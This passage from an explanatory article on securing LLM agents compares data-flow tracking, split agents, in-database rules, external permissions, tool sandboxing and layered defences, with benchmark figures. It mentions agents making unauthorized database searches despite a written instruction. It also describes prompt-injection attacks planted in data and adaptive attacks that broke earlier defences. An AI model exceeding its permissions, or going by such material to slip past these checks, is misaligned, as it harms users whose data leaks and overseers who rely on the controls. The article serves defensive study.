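                and untrusted(email) and sensitive(email)
```

The support assistant's developer could label each ticket with the customer who opened it, then refuse any email that carries another customer's label. This would keep the client list from leaking, but it would also block a reply in which the assistant used A-87 only to learn how to fix the fault.

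The refusal would happen because FORGE treats each output of a language model as depending on every message the model received. Once the assistant has read A-87, everything it writes afterwards carries that customer's label. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) explains why it is hard to be more precise. An ordinary program's code determines which inputs affect which outputs, but in a language model every input can influence the output to some extent. Measuring that influence usually requires access to the model's internals, which most providers don't offer.

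#### How much work do the labels block?

Palumbo and colleagues' results show how damaging this spread can be. They tested FORGE on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data agents read during banking, travel and office tasks. Using an agent that ran on GPT-4o, they tested each configuration five times on 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks.

They tried two policies. The strict one refuses any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted text. The selective one checks whether the user asked for that action and whether its target, such as a recipient, came from an acceptable source. In all the runs below, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results:

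| Defence besides the reminder | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool allowlist chosen by a model | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, strict policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| FORGE, selective policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

The last column leaves out attacks that the benchmark counted as successful only because the agent attempted calls that FORGE blocked. With those included, the selective policy's rate is 0.9%. The attacks that took effect worked through the agent's final answers, which FORGE didn't check in this test.

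Agents completed nearly twice as many tasks under the selective policy as under the strict one, with about the same protection. The selective policy still reduced completion of harmless tasks by 21 percentage points compared with the reminder alone. The tool allowlist reduced it by only 10 points, so a developer might prefer the allowlist where a leak would do little damage.

Refusals interfered much less with agents' work when the agents could correct a refused action. In another test, agents had to get a supervisor's approval before searching a US government database of drug labels. They made 40 unauthorized searches in 15 runs with only a written instruction, and none with FORGE. After each refusal by FORGE, they requested approval and tried again, and all 15 runs still reached the correct answer.

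#### Separating the agent that reads from the agent that acts

Kim and colleagues limit the spread of untrusted data by splitting the agent in two. The trusted part has the powerful tools but sees only a reference number in place of untrusted text. The untrusted part reads the text and has few permissions. The system runs a further check when untrusted data would affect a privileged action. On AgentDojo, their combined measure of finishing tasks and resisting attacks rose from 27.8% to 55.7%, and no attack succeeded.

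For the support assistant, a second model without an email tool could read A-87 and return only the number of a help article that solves the fault. If it returned a written explanation instead, that explanation could include a client list, which is too long to fit in an article number.

Splitting the agent works less well when untrusted text has to determine what the agent does. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an email and, if it is a meeting request, adds the meeting to a calendar. A support ticket is similar because the customer's text determines what the assistant should do. Existing systems ask the user to approve such actions, which brings back approval fatigue.

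#### What data-flow tracking needs

FORGE's guarantee depends on its monitor checking every relevant action (complete mediation) and using correct facts. The monitor misses any network connection that the agent's code opens without the libraries FORGE watches. FORGE can use a language model to translate a policy from English into formal rules, but someone has to check the translation because it may omit a condition.

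Narisetty and colleagues expect real deployments to fail mainly at the first step, when someone has to decide which data to trust. They report that one system treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Most systems also trust whatever the user types. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the employee pasted in the attacker's prompt, so these systems would have labelled it trusted.

### Enforcing rules inside the database

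A tracking system outside a database can record that a query returned a total, but not how many customers' records went into it. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) argue that databases should enforce rules about data use themselves. Their system, FlowGuard, goes beyond ordinary permissions on which tables a user can read by also checking how the rows of those tables combine into each result.

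Suppose the support assistant can query its company's database of fault reports, and a customer asks how long repairs usually take in her industry. If only one other company in that industry has reported a fault, the average reveals that company's repair time. A FlowGuard rule could require every figure to cover at least three companies. Whatever query the agent wrote, FlowGuard would add a count of distinct companies to it and drop any row with fewer than three.

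FlowGuard can also restrict changes, because the database holds both the old and the new value. One example rule lets an account become "verified" only if its previous status was "created". Another keeps possible prompt injections from the agent by returning only rows marked as sanitised. That rule depends on how reliably rows are marked. Summers and colleagues suggest having a user review the rows or running a pattern check, but a pattern check could miss an instruction in unfamiliar wording.

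In early speed tests on queries from a standard database benchmark, one FlowGuard rule added almost no time in most cases, while two methods that first recorded the full history of each result usually took at least ten times as long. Summers and colleagues didn't test whether FlowGuard reduces violations by real agents.

FlowGuard also checks each query separately, so it can allow two totals that each cover enough companies even when the difference between them reveals one company's figure. Summers and colleagues leave to future work rules that span several queries or follow data out of the database.

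FlowGuard rewrites queries, so a company can add it to its own database without changing the database software. Atlassian runs the database that holds Jira tickets, so the company can't add FlowGuard there, and Atlassian would have to offer rules like FlowGuard's itself.

### Adding permissions that a service lacks

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) proposes a way to add detailed permissions to a service from outside it. Each permission combines a piece of data with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. When an agent calls the calendar, AC4A works out which permissions the call needs and refuses it unless the user has granted all of them. An agent with permission only to read June can't read July or add an event in June.

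With AC4A, the support assistant's developer could group tickets by project and give the agent permission to read project A. The same permission would apply to the ticket tool, searches and Jira's web pages, where AC4A would hide the parts the agent may not read. A proxy that checks each tool separately needs a rule for each of these.

AC4A depends on a mapping from each call or page element to the data behind it. If the mapping lists only January for a call that also returns part of February, AC4A will let the February data through. The service's developers are best placed to write the mapping, but Sharma and Grossman wrote one for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's involvement. They warn that it could stop working when Microsoft changes the page. Page elements without a mapping stay visible, so an outdated mapping could expose a calendar that it used to hide.

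Permissions in AC4A last until someone removes them, so a user who lets an agent edit one event may also let it delete another on the same day. Limits on amounts, such as allowing only purchases under $200, are hard to express. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated the system on a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking, but did not measure how many violations it prevents or how much work it blocks.

### Finding out what a tool does

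A gateway can approve a call to a tool without any information about what the tool's code will do. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (2026), Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University give the example of a tool that is described as writing a file, but whose code also sends usage statistics over the network, which could leak information about a confidential project. The researchers added the statistics themselves to imitate a leak reported in OpenClaw.

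The system first analyses the tool's code, without running it, to find every way the code could affect files or the network. It summarises these effects, and the user's software checks the summary against a policy before each call. If the policy forbids network access, the software refuses to call the file-writing tool because it also sends statistics over the network.

Code analysis alone blocks too much, because it must cover everything the tool might do. The file path is usually supplied with the call, so the analysis can't rule out a write to any folder on the computer. The system therefore also uses small sandboxes inside the tool, one around each operation that affects files or the network. Each call has its own settings for these sandboxes, such as permission to write only in the project folder. The tool's developer has to add the sandboxes, and the code analysis checks that none is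 missing and that the tool can't alter the settings.

Adam and colleagues compared four kinds of protection in three scenarios, each with an intended version and a harmful one:

| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around all the tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and a sandbox for each operation | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

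In one scenario, an agent copies a settings file into a project and then publishes the project on GitHub. This is harmless unless the file contains a secret key. The fixed sandbox allowed the agent to publish the file whether or not it contained a key, while the combined system could publish the project without the file. But the researchers designed all three scenarios and supplied the correct policy for each, so the perfect score shows only that the method can work.

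A company can use the method only if the toolmaker adds the sandboxes and proves that its server runs the code that the analysis examined. The prototype supports only tools written in Rust. Adam and colleagues expect more calls to be wrongly refused for tools written in Python and JavaScript, which are harder to analyse. The prototype also filters web access only by domain, so it can't allow reading a site while forbidding posting to it.

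### Do these defences withstand an attacker who knows about them?

Most tests of these systems use a fixed set of attacks that existed before the defence did. Narisetty and colleagues, who work at the agent security company LaunchSafe, warn that such tests have misled researchers before. Twelve earlier defences relied on training models or detecting malicious text, and most were reported to stop almost all attacks. When other researchers tailored attacks to each defence, they broke most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

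To find out whether checks outside the model do better, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. Ordinary code applies the rules, but a language model writes and updates them. On part of AgentDojo, Progent cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. It also held up against an attack designed specifically against it, which succeeded 2.6% of the time.

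This evidence is encouraging but limited. The test covered one defence, one small model (Qwen 2.5 7B) and one attack design, and it hasn't been peer reviewed. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that the low rate may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

Progent also reduced the share of tasks that agents completed during standard attacks from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. In the office tasks, it reduced completion from 56.3% to 28.5% with no security benefit, because no attack had succeeded there without it.

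### Do several layers work better than one?

Since each of these systems misses something, a developer might combine several. The more their misses overlap, the less this helps. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get through both when the misses are independent, but 10% get through when both miss the same attacks.

Palumbo and colleagues' figures allow a rough test, because they ran each defence with and without the reminder of the user's request. On its own, the reminder cut attacks that took effect from 25.2% to 14.1%, or to 56% of their earlier level. If its misses were unrelated to those of the other defences, it should cut their rates in the same proportion:

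| Defence | Without the reminder | With it, if misses were unrelated | With it, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool allowlist chosen by a model | 4.2% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, selective policy | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The reminder helped FORGE at least as much as expected. It helped the allowlist less, perhaps because some attacks get past both. The numbers are small, so this is weak evidence. The reminder had a clearer effect on useful work. With FORGE's selective policy, it raised the share of tasks agents completed under attack from 49.4% to 63.8%. Adding a sentence to the prompt can therefore be worthwhile even when software outside the model enforces the rules.

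The objection to layering defences is that many share a blind spot. When Toyoda and colleagues combined a permission system with a gateway, both checked the same tool calls and left the other actions unchecked. Narisetty and colleagues list gaps shared by defences of this type. These defences restrict actions, so even two of them together wouldn't stop a malicious document from producing a misleading summary that a person then acts on.

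Layers can also share a source of information. If the support assistant's gateway and its data-flow labels both get the ticket number from the harness, a wrong number makes both fail.

Each layer can also block harmless requests. If three layers each wrongly blocked 5% of requests, independently of one another, together they would wrongly block about 14%. A developer therefore gains most from layers that act at different points or use different information. For the support assistant, a restricted Jira account, a tool gateway and an egress proxy meet that condition fairly well. Data-flow tracking would cover leaks between customers, which the other three miss, but it would also block some good replies.

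### Which layer suits which rule?

A rule usually belongs in the layer that has the information needed to check it and that the agent can't avoid. The table applies this to the support assistant's three rules and five others that a company might want:

| Rule | Best layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read only project A's tickets | Jira, through an account limited to project A | Jira checks every request, including any that bypass the proxy |
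| Write only to the customer who opened the ticket | Tool gateway | It can fill in the recipient from the ticket, which the mail service doesn't have |
| Never reveal customers' email addresses | Tool gateway, with a written rule for unusual forms | Software can remove addresses it recognises, and only a model might notice the rest |
| Never use one customer's data in a reply to another | Data-flow tracking | The email doesn't show where its text came from |
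| Give statistics only for groups of three or more companies | Database | Only the database has the rows behind each figure |
| Never refund more than $200 | Tool gateway | The amount is in the call, and the gateway can keep a running total |
| Send nothing to servers outside an approved list | Egress proxy, with firewall rules that force traffic through it | This also covers scripts, which don't make tool calls |
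| Include only the personal details that a reply needs | System prompt | The decision depends on what the customer asked, which fixed code can't judge |
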